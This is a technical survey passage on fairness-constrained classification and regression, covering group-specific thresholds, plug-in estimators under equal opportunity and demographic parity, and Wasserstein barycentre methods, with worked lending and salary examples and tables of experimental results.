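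Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that requiring parity at every cut-off is often too restrictive for regression and can greatly reduce accuracy. They impose parity only at chosen scores or quantiles, again with predictions on a grid, and prove finite-sample bounds on the parity violations and on a penalized risk. For example, a bank that will only use cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 could require parity at just those two.

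## Group-specific thresholds and consistent fair classification

A bank that already has a good estimate of η, each applicant's chance of repaying, may be able to make fair decisions by giving each group its own cut-off, without a new training method. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this kind of post-processing, along with the definitions of equal opportunity and equalized odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

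### Adjusting a trained score

The method uses only a new applicant's score and group S. Under equal opportunity, each group gets one cut-off. Raising it lowers the share of good payers the bank approves, so if the score is continuous, the bank can reach any target share in both groups. The bank then picks the target with the lowest total cost.

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, and one cut-off per group usually can't achieve both. Suppose a cut-off for men approves 80% of good payers and 10% of defaulters. The score is less informative for women, so a cut-off that approves 80% of good payers also approves 20% of defaulters. To match the women's rates, the bank could ignore the score for one man in seven, chosen at random, and approve four fifths of those men by lottery. It would still approve 80% of good payers among men,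 but the share of defaulters approved would rise to 20%. An equalized-odds rule therefore has to treat every group's score as if it were as uninformative as the worst group's. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the bank bears the cost and can reduce it by finding features that predict well in every group.

Hardt and colleagues calculated the profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and race as the protected attribute. They assumed that the lender makes money when more than 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. They chose to ignore sampling error and treated the sample as the whole population.

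Cut-offs on η do as well as more complicated rules. Any fair rule that uses all the features can be replaced by one that depends only on η and S. For each applicant, the new rule draws a random person with the same η from the same group and applies the original rule to that person's features. The two people are equally likely to repay, so the error and the approval rates for good payers and defaulters stay the same. An optimal fair rule of this form therefore always exists.

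Hardt and colleagues also bound the extra error from using an imperfect score in place of η. Among good payers or defaulters in a given group, the share of people above a cut-off may differ between the score and η. If d is the largest such difference over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes, the error of the best fair rule based on the score exceeds that of the best fair rule overall by at most 2√2·d, which is about 0.14 when d = 0.05.

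They also construct two populations with the same joint distribution of outcomes, groups and scores. In one, S itself helps to predict repayment, and the fair score leaves it out. In the other, wealth explains the whole link between S and repayment, and the fair score has to correct wealth for S. A method of this kind cannot tell the two populations apart and makes the same adjustment in both, although many people would judge the two cases differently.

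### The best rule under equal opportunity

In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2020), Chzhen, Denis and colleagues derived an explicit formula for the cut-offs on η under equal opportunity. The formula uses a single number θ to determine both cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues had given no explicit formula for the cut-offs.

Let p₁ = P(Y = 1, S = 1) and p₀ = P(Y = 1, S = 0) be the shares of the population who are good payers from each group. Put a price θ on the difference between the groups' true positive rates and minimise

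error + θ × (true positive rate in group 1 − true positive rate in group 0).

Approving someone adds a mistake with probability 1 − η and avoids one with probability η, so it changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η. In group 1 it also raises the true positive rate in proportion to η/p₁, at price θ. Approval is therefore worthwhile when 1 − 2η + θη/p₁ ≤ 0. The same argument for group 0, with the sign of θ reversed, gives the rule

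approve in group 1 if η ≥ 1/(2 − θ/p₁),

approve in group 0 if η ≥ 1/(2 + θ/p₀).

With θ = 0, both cut-offs are the usual 1/2. The correct θ is the one that makes the two true positive rates equal.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for loans, and 300 of the men and 100 of the women would repay. Then p₁ = 300/1,000 = 0.3 and p₀ = 100/1,000 = 0.1. Suppose also that a cut-off of 1/2 approves 80% of the men who would repay and 60% of the women who would, and that θ = 0.06 makes these two rates equal. The cut-offs become 1/(2 − 0.2) ≈ 0.556 for men and 1/(2 + 0.6) ≈ 0.385 for women.

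Suppose 28 men have η between 0.5 and 0.556, 34 women have η between 0.385 and 0.5, and 15 people in each group would repay. Refusing these men and approving these women brings both true positive rates to 75%. Among the men, the bank wrongly refuses 15 who would repay but correctly refuses 13 who would default, a net increase of two mistakes. Among the women, it wrongly approves 19 who would default but correctly approves 15 who would repay, a net increase of four. These six extra mistakes raise the error rate by 0.6 percentage points.

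At these cut-offs, narrowing the gap by one percentage point adds the same number of expected mistakes in either group. Refusing one more man at the cut-off adds 0.11 expected mistakes and narrows the gap by 0.19 percentage points. Approving one more woman adds 0.23 mistakes and narrows it by 0.38 points. Both ratios are 0.6 mistakes per percentage point. When the error rate and the gap are on the same scale, the ratio is 0.06, which is θ. If the two ratios differed, the bank could reach equality with fewer mistakes by moving one cut-off further and the other less.

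### Estimating θ without labels

Chzhen and colleagues turn the formula into a two-stage plug-in estimator. The first stage produces an estimate η̂ from n labelled examples, using any method that outputs probabilities, such as logistic regression or a random forest. The second stage uses a separate sample of N people with known X and S but no label. It estimates p₁ and p₀ by multiplying the average of η̂ in each group by the group's share of this sample. It then tries values of θ between −2 and 2, computes the two cut-offs for each, and keeps the θ with the smallest measured gap in true positive rates.

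It may seem impossible to measure a true positive rate without knowing who repays. But for any rule h that uses only X and S,

P(h = 1 | S = s, Y = 1) = P(h = 1, Y = 1 | S = s) / P(Y = 1 | S = s) = E[η h | S = s] / E[η | S = s].

The last expression contains no labels. Suppose five women in the unlabelled sample have estimated repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the bank expects 2.5 of them to repay. A cut-off of 0.385 approves the first three, of whom the bank expects 2.1 to repay, so the estimated true positive rate is 2.1/2.5 = 84%.

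This estimate uses every member of the group, whereas an audit with labels can use only the good payers. A bank also has many unlabelled records, such as refused applicants and recent borrowers whose loans are still running. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on η̂. If the five women's true chances were 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the bank would still expect 2.5 good payers, but the true positive rate would be 1.8/2.5 = 72%. The bank could not detect this error from unlabelled data alone.

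### What the consistency theorem assumes

Under four main assumptions, Chzhen and colleagues prove that this estimator is consistent in both risk and fairness as n and N grow. Their benchmark is the best of all deterministic rules that satisfy equal opportunity, whereas the benchmark in the reduction's guarantee is the best mixture of rules from a class the user chooses.

The population must have no atoms in η, meaning that no positive share of either group has the same value of η. Otherwise the true positive rate can jump as the cut-off moves. Suppose 40 of the 100 good payers among the women have identical features and an η of 0.45. As the women's cut-off falls past 0.45, their true positive rate rises by 40 points at once, and no cut-off gives a rate in between. The bank could still equalise the rates by moving the men's cut-off, but this may cause more mistakes than approving some of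 the tied women by lottery. The remedy is to randomise at the cut-off, as Hardt and colleagues do for equalized odds.

The same assumption requires some people in each group to have η of at least 1/2, which can fail for rare outcomes such as fraud. The proof uses this requirement only to show that θ lies between −2 and 2, so without it the formula can still hold, but the search might miss the right value of θ.

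The most demanding assumption is that the average absolute difference between η̂ and η goes to zero in both groups. Many methods satisfy it under suitable conditions, including nearest neighbours if η has bounded slope, regularised logistic regression if the logistic model is correct, and random forests in several settings. If a bank fits a logistic model to a population that doesn't follow one, η̂ converges to the wrong function. The second stage then equalises the wrong quantities, which only a better model can fix.

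The average of η̂ in each group must also stay above some level c, which may shrink to zero but more slowly than 1/√N. The estimated true positive rate has this average in its denominator. If a learner gives nearly everyone in a group an estimate close to zero, both the numerator and denominator are tiny, and small sampling errors can change the rate greatly. Raising every estimate below c to c solves the problem. With c = N^(−1/4), for example, the minimum is 0.1 for 10,000 unlabelled people. Raising the estimates changes none of them by more than c, so it doesn't affect consistency.

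Finally, η̂ itself must have no atoms. Many learners violate this. The average label of ten nearest neighbours can take only eleven values, and a decision tree gives the same estimate to everyone in a leaf. If a third of the women get an estimate of exactly 0.4, they all cross the cut-off together, and there may be no θ that brings the measured gap close to zero. Chzhen and colleagues suggest adding a small perturbation to the estimates and letting it shrink as the samples grow. A random perturbation in effect breaks ties between applicants by lottery.

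### The proof and the missing rate

The proof introduces an intermediate rule that uses the same η̂ as the estimator but takes its cut-offs from the true distribution of features and groups, as if the bank had unlimited unlabelled data. The excess risk then splits into two parts.

The gap between the intermediate rule and the best fair rule comes entirely from errors in η̂. The correct θ minimises a convex function that depends on η, and Chzhen and colleagues use this to show that the extra risk is at most a multiple of the average error in η̂. In the example, where half of the men and a quarter of the women would repay, the multiple is 28 if the average error is the same in both groups.

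The gap between the estimator and the intermediate rule comes mostly from the unlabelled sample. Once η̂ is fixed, every candidate rule is a cut-off on one number per person, so uniform convergence over all cut-offs holds with an error of order 1/√N, however many features or parameters went into η̂. The method of Cotter and colleagues with separate validation data avoids dependence on model complexity for much the same reason, since its second sample chooses only a few multipliers. Dividing by the average estimate can increase the error to order 1/(c√N), so c must not shrink too fast.

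For fairness, the proof contains a bound that holds at every sample size. If e₁ and e₀ are the average errors of η̂ in the two groups, the expected unfairness is at most

2e₁/P(Y = 1 | S = 1) + 2e₀/P(Y = 1 | S = 0) + a term of order 1/√N,

where the last term also grows if the average estimate in a group is small. With average errors of 0.05 in the example, the first two terms come to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the bound is of little use even with unlimited unlabelled data. Bringing them down to 0.05 would take an average error of about 0.004.

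The published theorem nevertheless states only limits. Chzhen and colleagues explain that their proof would yield finite-sample results, but the rate would depend on how fast η̂ converges, which varies greatly between settings. If a logistic model with a fixed number of features is correct, η̂'s average error typically shrinks like 1/√n. If the bank knows only that η is a function of ten features with bounded slope, the error may shrink as slowly as n^(−1/12). A single rate would therefore be wrong in some settings or very pessimistic in others.

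### Experiments on five data sets

Chzhen and colleagues applied their cut-offs to five kinds of model on five data sets. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave the best results. Each cell of the table shows test accuracy followed by the equal-opportunity gap.

| Data set | Random forest | With Hardt and colleagues' method | With Chzhen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.83, 0.09 | 0.79, 0.07 | 0.81, 0.03 |
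| COMPAS | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.76, 0.07 | 0.76, 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.86, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.03 |
| German credit | 0.78, 0.09 | 0.76, 0.06 | 0.77, 0.02 |
| Drug use | 0.86, 0.29 | 0.82, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.04 |

The new method reduced the gap by more than half in every case and lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. The older post-processing method was less reliable with weaker models. For a linear support vector machine on COMPAS, it raised the gap from 0.15 to 0.21, while the new method lowered it to 0.05.

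The closest competitor was the constrained training method of Donini and colleagues. With nonlinear support vector machines, the two methods performed about equally. On Adult, for instance, the new method had an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.81 and 0.01 for Donini and colleagues. The advantage of the random forests in the table therefore comes largely from the forests being more accurate to begin with. Being able to use forests is still a practical advantage of post-processing, because Donini and colleagues' method is not easy to adapt to them.

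The theorem does not strictly cover these results, because its proof requires independent samples for the two stages and Chzhen and colleagues used the same data for both. They did so because the data sets came without unlabelled examples and some were small.

In a further experiment on COMPAS and Adult, Chzhen and colleagues did separate the labelled and unlabelled samples. They kept the labels for a tenth of each data set and increased the unlabelled sample from zero to eight tenths. Over 30 repetitions with random forests, both accuracy and fairness improved as the unlabelled sample grew. With the largest unlabelled sample, accuracy was 0.71 on COMPAS and 0.80 on Adult, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.04. Compared with the results in the table, which used far more labels, the gaps were only 0.01 larger, but accuracy was five points lower on both data sets. The unlabelled data helped to place the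 cut-offs but did not make up for a poorer η̂.

### Several classes

Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, extend the approach to outcomes with K classes, under demographic parity. Their measure of unfairness is the largest difference, over all classes, between the shares of the two groups that receive that prediction. Code the groups as s = 1 and s = −1, and let πₛ be a group's share of the population and pₖ(x, s) the probability of class k. With a disparity cap ε, the best rule predicts the class with the largest value of

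πₛ pₖ(x, s) − s βₖ,

where the numbers βₖ play the role of θ, one for each class. If the unconstrained rule already respects the cap, all of them can be zero. Otherwise the best rule uses up the whole allowance, and its unfairness equals ε.

Suppose a bank predicts whether applicants will repay in full, repay in part or default, and one applicant's probabilities are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. Without a constraint, the bank predicts default. Let the groups' shares be 0.6 and 0.4, and let β be 0.02, 0 and −0.02 for the three outcomes. In the larger group, coded 1, the adjusted scores are 0.160, 0.198 and 0.242, so the prediction is still default. In the smaller group, they are 0.140, 0.132 and 0.128, so the prediction becomes full repayment, the least likely outcome.

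With two classes, the rule becomes cut-offs of 1/2 + β/(2π₁) and 1/2 − β/(2π₋₁), where β is now a single number. The multipliers in the reduction move the cut-offs in the same way when the learner can use S. The formula for equal opportunity differs because that criterion counts only approvals of applicants who would repay, while demographic parity counts all approvals equally.

This difference also strengthens the guarantee. Under demographic parity, the bank can measure unfairness in the second stage by counting predictions, so a poor η̂ makes the rule less accurate but not unfair. Denis and colleagues therefore prove fairness bounds that hold for every population, as well as rates for a risk that combines error and unfairness. These rates are faster if few people are close to a tie between classes. To avoid atoms, they add a small random number to each estimated probability.

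The post-processing method in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* also handles equal opportunity and equalized odds, without the assumption about atoms. It draws a class at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ), rather than always predicting the class with the highest adjusted score. A small τ makes the draw almost deterministic. With m classes, the excess risk is at most τ ln m plus a term of order (1 + 1/τ)E, where E is the sum of the errors in the estimated probabilities, the sampling error and the errors in the estimated group frequencies. A smaller τ reduces the first term but increases the second. Choosing τ to balance them gives a bound of order √E when E is small, so halving the bound requires reducing E by a factor of four.

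The same work also has a training-time method, whose bound has a different weakness. This bound includes a term for the complexity of the model class, as the original reduction's bound does, and compares the learned classifier with the best fair classifier in that class. The post-processing bound has no such term, but a rich model fitted to little data will usually estimate probabilities with large errors, and these enter the bound through E.

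### Sets of classes

Some classifiers can return a set of candidate classes when a case is ambiguous. They make a mistake only if the true class is missing from the set, and a limit on the average set size prevents them from listing every class. *Set to Be Fair* (Cohen, Denis and Hebiri, 2025) adds demographic parity by requiring that each class appear in the sets equally often in every group.

The best rule again uses cut-offs. It includes class k for a member of group s if pₖ(x, s) ≥ λ + γₖₛ/πₛ, where λ controls the average set size and the γs adjust the cut-off for each class and group. Cohen and colleagues estimate λ and the γs from N unlabelled examples. They prove that the expected unfairness is at most CK/√N for every population and every estimate of the class probabilities, where K is the number of classes and C is a universal constant. The same bound applies to the difference between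 the average set size and its target. With twice as many classes, the bound requires four times as much unlabelled data to guarantee the same fairness. The bound on excess risk, however, depends on the largest error in the estimated probabilities over all feature values, which is harder to control than the average error in the theorem for equal opportunity.

Finding all the cut-offs together becomes slow when there are many classes, so Cohen and colleagues also propose a faster version. It starts with a single cut-off that gives the right average size and then corrects each class separately. For example, suppose one group makes up two thirds of people. If a class appears in the sets of 60% of that group and 30% of the other, it appears in 50% of sets overall. New cut-offs for each group then bring both rates to 50%, which leaves the average size unchanged. This version has the same guarantees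 for fairness and size, but its risk can be higher than the optimum.

On simulated data with four classes, the ordinary set-valued classifier became more unfair as the allowed size grew. The fair version reduced unfairness by as much as 0.8 and increased the risk slightly. The two fair versions performed similarly, although the slower one occasionally violated its constraints for numerical reasons when the risk was close to zero. Cohen and colleagues also predicted cannabis use in a survey of 1,885 people, with a college degree as the protected attribute. In that survey, the fair classifier had nearly zero unfairness and about the same risk as the ordinary one.

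### Thresholds or constrained training

In a large comparison by Cruz and Hardt, group-specific thresholds matched or beat every other method, which agrees with this theory. Constrained training could still do better if it produced more useful scores. Cruz and Hardt tested this with a method they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and chooses new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy alone. If the constraint had damaged the scores, the model would remain inaccurate. On ACSIncome, a census data set of 1.6 million people, the models after unprocessing had accuracy and unfairness in the same range as models trained without a constraint. The scores seem to have been largely interchangeable, and most of the difference between the models came from their thresholds.

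Fairness methods can still be useful before post-processing. On three of the five census tasks, one of these methods produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Two of those models used a preprocessing step that removes correlations with race, and the third came from grid search. A bank that wants the best scores could therefore include such models among its candidates and set the thresholds afterwards.

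Cruz and Hardt also made post-processing more flexible by allowing disparity up to a chosen cap. Standard software could impose only exact equalized odds, which often requires random decisions. Their version is a linear program that usually takes a few seconds to solve. In one of their examples, allowing a violation of 0.05 removed the need for randomisation. FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting during training, took only slightly longer than ordinary gradient boosting.

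This evidence has little bearing on small samples. Cruz and Hardt chose the thresholds on a labelled validation set containing a fifth of the data, more than 300,000 people for ACSIncome, so sampling error hardly mattered. Their smallest data set, a survey of medical expenditure, had about 10,000 validation examples across three racial groups. The results on it agreed with those on the other data sets, but the confidence intervals were wide, and Cruz and Hardt note that scores learned from less data may be further from η. They did not test images or text.

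When Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest racial groups, two of the census tasks also left almost nothing to correct, because the most accurate models violated equalized odds by less than 0.01. On ACSIncome the violation was 0.16 with two groups and 0.38 with four.

Constrained training has a clearer advantage when the bank must use a model too simple to estimate η, as in the example of Woodworth and colleagues, or can't use S at decision time. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* covers the case without S and includes a test that combines constrained training with post-processing. On two tabular data sets, its models trained under equalized odds until the violation fell below a set level, and post-processing then reduced it further. The combination generally performed between the two methods used alone. The main experiments compared training methods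 only with each other and post-processing methods only with each other, so they do not show which approach is better when S is unavailable.

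## Estimating the best regression function under demographic parity

Group-specific cut-offs correct a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, but a model that predicts a number, such as a salary or a grade, needs a correction over its whole range. For squared error and demographic parity, the best correction has an explicit formula. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) found it in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) found it independently in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. The second team also derived the cut-offs for equal opportunity.

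Like those cut-offs, the formula uses each new person's S. Unlike the reduction for regression, it needs no grid or repeated training. The risk of a predictor g is its expected squared distance from the regression function f*, E[(g − f*)²]. This equals the mean squared error of g in predicting Y minus that of f*.

### The distance between groups and their barycentre

Let Q(t) be the quantile function of a distribution, the value that a share t of the population does not exceed. The Wasserstein-2 distance W₂ between two distributions μ and ν on the line satisfies

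W₂²(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(t) − Q_ν(t))² dt.

This is the smallest average squared distance by which one can move the values of μ to turn them into ν. On a line, keeping the values in order achieves this minimum. For example, to turn the predictions 1 and 2 into 3 and 6, one can send 1 to 3 and 2 to 6, which gives an average squared distance of (4 + 16)/2 = 10. Sending 1 to 6 and 2 to 3 gives (25 + 1)/2 = 13. Reversing the order of two values never lowers the average, so it is enough to compare the distributions rank by rank.

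Unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, W₂ depends on how far apart the predictions are. In the earlier example, where every man scores 0.50 and every woman 0.51, W₂ is only 0.01.

Let νₛ be the distribution of f* in group s, and pₛ the group's share of the population. The barycentre ν* is the distribution with the lowest weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' distributions, Σ pₛ W₂²(νₛ, ν*). The integrand at each rank t depends only on the quantiles at that rank, so we can minimise at each rank separately. The weighted average of several numbers minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to them, so the barycentre's quantile function is Σ pₛ Qₛ(t).

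### The best fair predictor

Suppose f* has a density in every group, so that no positive share of a group has exactly the same prediction. Let Fₛ(v) be the share of group s with a prediction of at most v. The best predictor under demographic parity is then

g*(x, s) = Σ pᵣ Qᵣ(Fₛ(f*(x, s))), with the sum running over all groups r,

and its risk is Σ pₛ W₂²(νₛ, ν*). In words, find the person's rank within their own group, look up the prediction at that rank in every group, and take the weighted average.

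Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. Suppose a woman at the 70th percentile of women has a market salary of $40,000, and a man at the 70th percentile of men has one of $50,000. If 80% of the population are men, the formula gives both 0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 40,000 = $48,000. An employer who hires both pays $6,000 more than at market rates. If the workforce has the same mix as the population, total payroll stays the same, since four men lose $2,000 each for every woman who gains $8,000.

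Now suppose the two groups are equally large and their predictions are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 2 in group 1. Someone in group 0 with a prediction of 0.5 has the same rank as someone in group 1 with 2.5, so both get the average, 1.5. Everyone in group 0 moves up by 1 and everyone in group 1 moves down by 1. Both groups end up with a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, at a risk of 1. Cruder predictors can also be fair, but predicting 1 for everybody has a risk of 2, and drawing everybody's score at random from this shared distribution has a risk of 3.

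With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, both groups' predictions move to N(0.4, 1) instead. The risk falls to 0.64, but predictions move by 1.6 for the smaller group and by only 0.4 for the larger one. Chzhen and Schreuder allow weights other than the population shares, and also predictors that remove only part of the unfairness.

If the spreads differ, the correction is no longer a simple shift. Suppose the groups are equally large again, but group 1 follows N(2, 9), with a standard deviation of 3. The barycentre is then N(1, 4).

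| Rank within the group | f* in group 0 | f* in group 1 | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| 16% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 84% | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 98% | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Group 0 has the lower average, yet predictions fall for the 16% of its members who start below −1. The risk is 2, half from equalising the averages and half from equalising the spreads.

### Why no fair predictor does better

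If g is a fair predictor, its predictions have the same distribution ν in every group. Within group s, g turns predictions distributed as νₛ into predictions distributed as ν. The average squared change is at least W₂²(νₛ, ν), the minimum over all ways of doing this. Averaging over the groups shows that the risk of g is at least Σ pₛ W₂²(νₛ, ν), which the barycentre minimises by definition.

The formula reaches this lower bound. If f* has a density in each group, the ranks Fₛ(f*(X, s)) are uniform on [0, 1] within each group. Applying the same quantile function to these ranks gives every group the same distribution, so g* is fair. g* also preserves the order of predictions within each group, so it moves them to this common distribution with as little change as possible.

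Without a density, the ranks are not evenly spread, and the best fair predictor may need to randomize. For example, if everyone in group 0 has a prediction of 0 and the predictions in group 1 follow N(2, 1), the best fair predictor gives each member of group 0 a random rank.

Le Gouic and colleagues prove the lower bound for any fairness requirement that depends only on the distribution of predictions in each group, and show that the bound is exact when the densities exist. One such requirement limits how much average predictions vary between groups. In the example with unequal spreads, requiring only equal averages gives a risk of 1 instead of 2.

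In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that for many losses besides squared error, the best fair predictor still applies one common quantile function to each person's rank within their group. They assume that the outcome depends on the features and the group only through f*, and that the expected loss satisfies a smoothness and curvature condition. At each rank, the best common value minimises the weighted average of the groups' expected losses. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, this value is the weighted average of the groups' values of f* at that rank.

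Absolute error leads to a median, which usually has no closed form. In the salary example, if actual salaries vary little around f*, this median is close to $50,000, the men's figure, so nearly all of the adjustment is to the women's salaries. For losses that give no closed-form solution, Feng and colleagues estimate the common quantile function by minimising the measured loss, and prove consistency and convergence rates.

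### Whether to preserve rank within a group

The best fair predictor keeps the order within each group because this minimises the error. Demographic parity does not require this, and the order can reverse across groups. In the first normal example, someone in group 0 moves from 0.5 to 1.5 and overtakes someone in group 1 who moves from 2 to 1.

Chzhen and colleagues defend this on the principle that candidates with the same rank in their own groups should receive the same salary. The principle is persuasive if the groups are equally skilled and market salaries differ because of discrimination, but less so if the groups differ in skill. Suppose only the strongest women apply for a job because the others expect to be rejected. The median woman among the applicants is then better qualified than the median man, but the formula gives both the same salary.

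Ranks also carry over any unfairness within a group. If the market underpays women who took parental leave, these women still rank below other women after the correction.

Another problem arises when the features are less informative for one group. The predictions for that group then cluster around the average, as they do for group 0 in the table, where the correction doubles the difference between any two people's predictions. If the predictions cluster because the features are poor, the employer ends up paying people very different salaries on weak evidence.

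### The estimator

The formula suggests a plug-in estimator. Only f* requires labelled data, because the ranks, quantiles and group shares depend on people's features and groups but not on their outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fit any regressor f̂ on n labelled examples.
2. Take Nₛ unlabelled people from each group s and split them into two halves.
3. Compute f̂ for all of them and add a little random noise to each prediction, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001.
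4. For a new person, compute f̂, add noise, and find the person's rank in the first half of their own group.
5. Look up the prediction at that rank in the second half of every group, and average these predictions using the estimated group shares.

Suppose the unlabelled sample contains 1,000 women and 4,000 men. If a new woman's prediction exceeds those of 350 of the 500 women in the first half of the sample, her rank is 70%. Her fair prediction is then 0.2 times the 350th lowest prediction among the other 500 women plus 0.8 times the 1,400th lowest among 2,000 men. The program sorts the predictions once and then needs only a quick search for each new person.

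The noise breaks ties, such as those within a leaf of a regression tree. Even tiny noise can have a large effect on tied people. If 30% of the women share a prediction, the noise determines whether one of them ranks at, say, the 40th or the 69th percentile of women, and her final prediction depends on the men's predictions at that rank. Two women with identical features can therefore get clearly different salaries, and so can the same woman if the program draws new noise each time.

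### Fair with any regressor, accurate only with a good one

The fairness guarantee holds for every population and every regressor. For any two groups s and r, the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between their predictions is at most

6/√(min(Nₛ, Nᵣ) + 1),

where the expectation is over the draw of the data. With 1,000 women and 4,000 men, the bound is 0.19. Lowering it to 0.05 takes about 14,400 people from the smaller group. The bound is conservative. If the predictions have no ties, the standard large-sample approximation gives an average distance of about 0.04 for 1,000 women and 4,000 men.

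The fairness bound does not depend on the quality of f̂, because the employer fits f̂ before using the unlabelled sample. A new person is then another draw from their group, so their rank among the group's sample is close to evenly distributed. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the remaining error at all thresholds at once, and this bound does not depend on the number of features or parameters. The reduction's fairness bound, by contrast, grows with the complexity of the model class.

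Chzhen and colleagues also prove a bound that compares the groups' distributions of predictions averaged over all possible samples. This bound is much smaller, at 2/(min(Nₛ, Nᵣ) + 2), or 0.002 in the example, and is exactly zero when the groups' samples are the same size. But a method can satisfy it by favouring women on half of the samples and men on the other half, so an employer with one sample should rely on the larger bound.

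Neither bound says anything about accuracy. A regressor that produces random numbers passes both. For accuracy, Chzhen and colleagues prove that

E|ĝ − g*| ≤ C · max{ bₙ^(−1/2), Σ pₛ Nₛ^(−1/2), √(number of groups / N) },

where ĝ is the estimator, N is the number of people used to estimate the group shares, and C does not depend on the sample sizes. The first term is the error of f̂, which shrinks at a speed that depends on the regressor and the population, as it did for the cut-offs. The other two terms come from the unlabelled sample, and both are of order N^(−1/2) if people enter it at random. With enough unlabelled data, the fair predictor therefore converges as fast as f̂ does.

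No estimator can improve on this rate for every population, because in some populations f* is already fair, so estimating g* is the same problem as estimating f*. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) goes further and gives a convergence rate for the estimated map from ordinary to fair predictions.

The accuracy theorem requires two assumptions that the fairness bound does not. At almost every point, large errors of f̂ must be very unlikely, with a typical error of order bₙ^(−1/2). Linear regression, nearest neighbours and local polynomials satisfy this under suitable conditions.

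The density of f* in each group must also stay between two positive constants. The upper limit matters because small errors in f̂ can cause large changes in the ranks of people whose true predictions are nearly equal. Suppose the true predictions in group 0 all lie within 0.001 of the same value, while those in group 1 are spread over several units. An error of 0.001 can then move somebody in group 0 from the bottom rank to the top and so greatly change their fair prediction.

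The lower limit makes the quantiles easy to estimate, but it forces all predictions in a group into a bounded range. Normal distributions violate this limit, so the theorem does not cover even the example of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1). Chzhen and colleagues believe a condition on the moments of f* could replace the lower limit, while the upper limit seems necessary.

Le Gouic and colleagues prove consistency for a similar estimator, which predicts only for a fixed batch of people and also uses their features to estimate the distributions. Their theorem requires bounded estimates that converge to f* in mean squared error and whose slopes stay below a common limit. The last condition excludes regression trees, whose predictions jump. Under these conditions, the distribution of the fair predictions converges to the barycentre. The theorem does not cover the convergence of each person's prediction,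 and they do not establish a rate of convergence.

### Experiments

Chzhen and colleagues compared their method with six others on five data sets, averaging over 30 random splits with 70% of the data for training. Each cell of the table gives the mean squared error of a random forest on test data, followed by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between groups.

| Outcome to predict | Random forest | With the reduction for regression | With the barycentre method |
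|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| Law school grades | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| Grades in a youth survey | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Grades at two Portuguese schools | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| University grades | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

On average, the barycentre method's distances were about 53% lower than the reduction's, and its errors were about 12% higher. These averages do not settle which method is better, because the two reached different levels of unfairness. Comparing them at equal unfairness would require a version of the barycentre method that achieves only partial parity.

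Some of the distances are also surprisingly small. The Portuguese data cover 649 students, so a test set has about 195. If those students were independent of the data used for the correction, even an exactly fair predictor would show an average distance above 0.1 by chance in a sample this small. The reported 0.02 and the reduction's 0.07 are therefore hard to interpret as measurements on new people.

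### Parity only at chosen scores

On the crime data, full parity raised the squared error by 65%. Several papers from 2026 reduce this cost by asking for less.

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the groups' prediction distributions differ by up to a chosen Wasserstein distance. With two groups and squared error, the type of distance determines how the gap between the groups shrinks at each rank. Suppose the gap is 1 at one rank and 4 at another. A cap on W₂ multiplies both gaps by the same factor, for example reducing them to 0.5 and 2. A cap of 2 on W∞, the largest gap, leaves the first at 1 and reduces the second to 2. A cap on W₁, the average gap, subtracts the same amount from each but stops at zero, so subtracting 2 leaves 0 and 2.

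The localized approach of Charpentier and colleagues drops the constraint everywhere except at a few cut-offs. For each cut-off zₘ, the user prescribes the share ℓₘ of every group that should score at or below it. Scores must lie between −A and A, on a grid of K equally spaced values. The best such predictor gives each person the grid value y that minimises

pₛ (y − f*(x, s))² + Σₘ λₛₘ · 1{y ≤ zₘ},

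where the indicator 1{y ≤ zₘ} is 1 if y is at or below the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The multiplier λₛₘ is a charge for staying at or below cut-off m, or a reward if it is negative.

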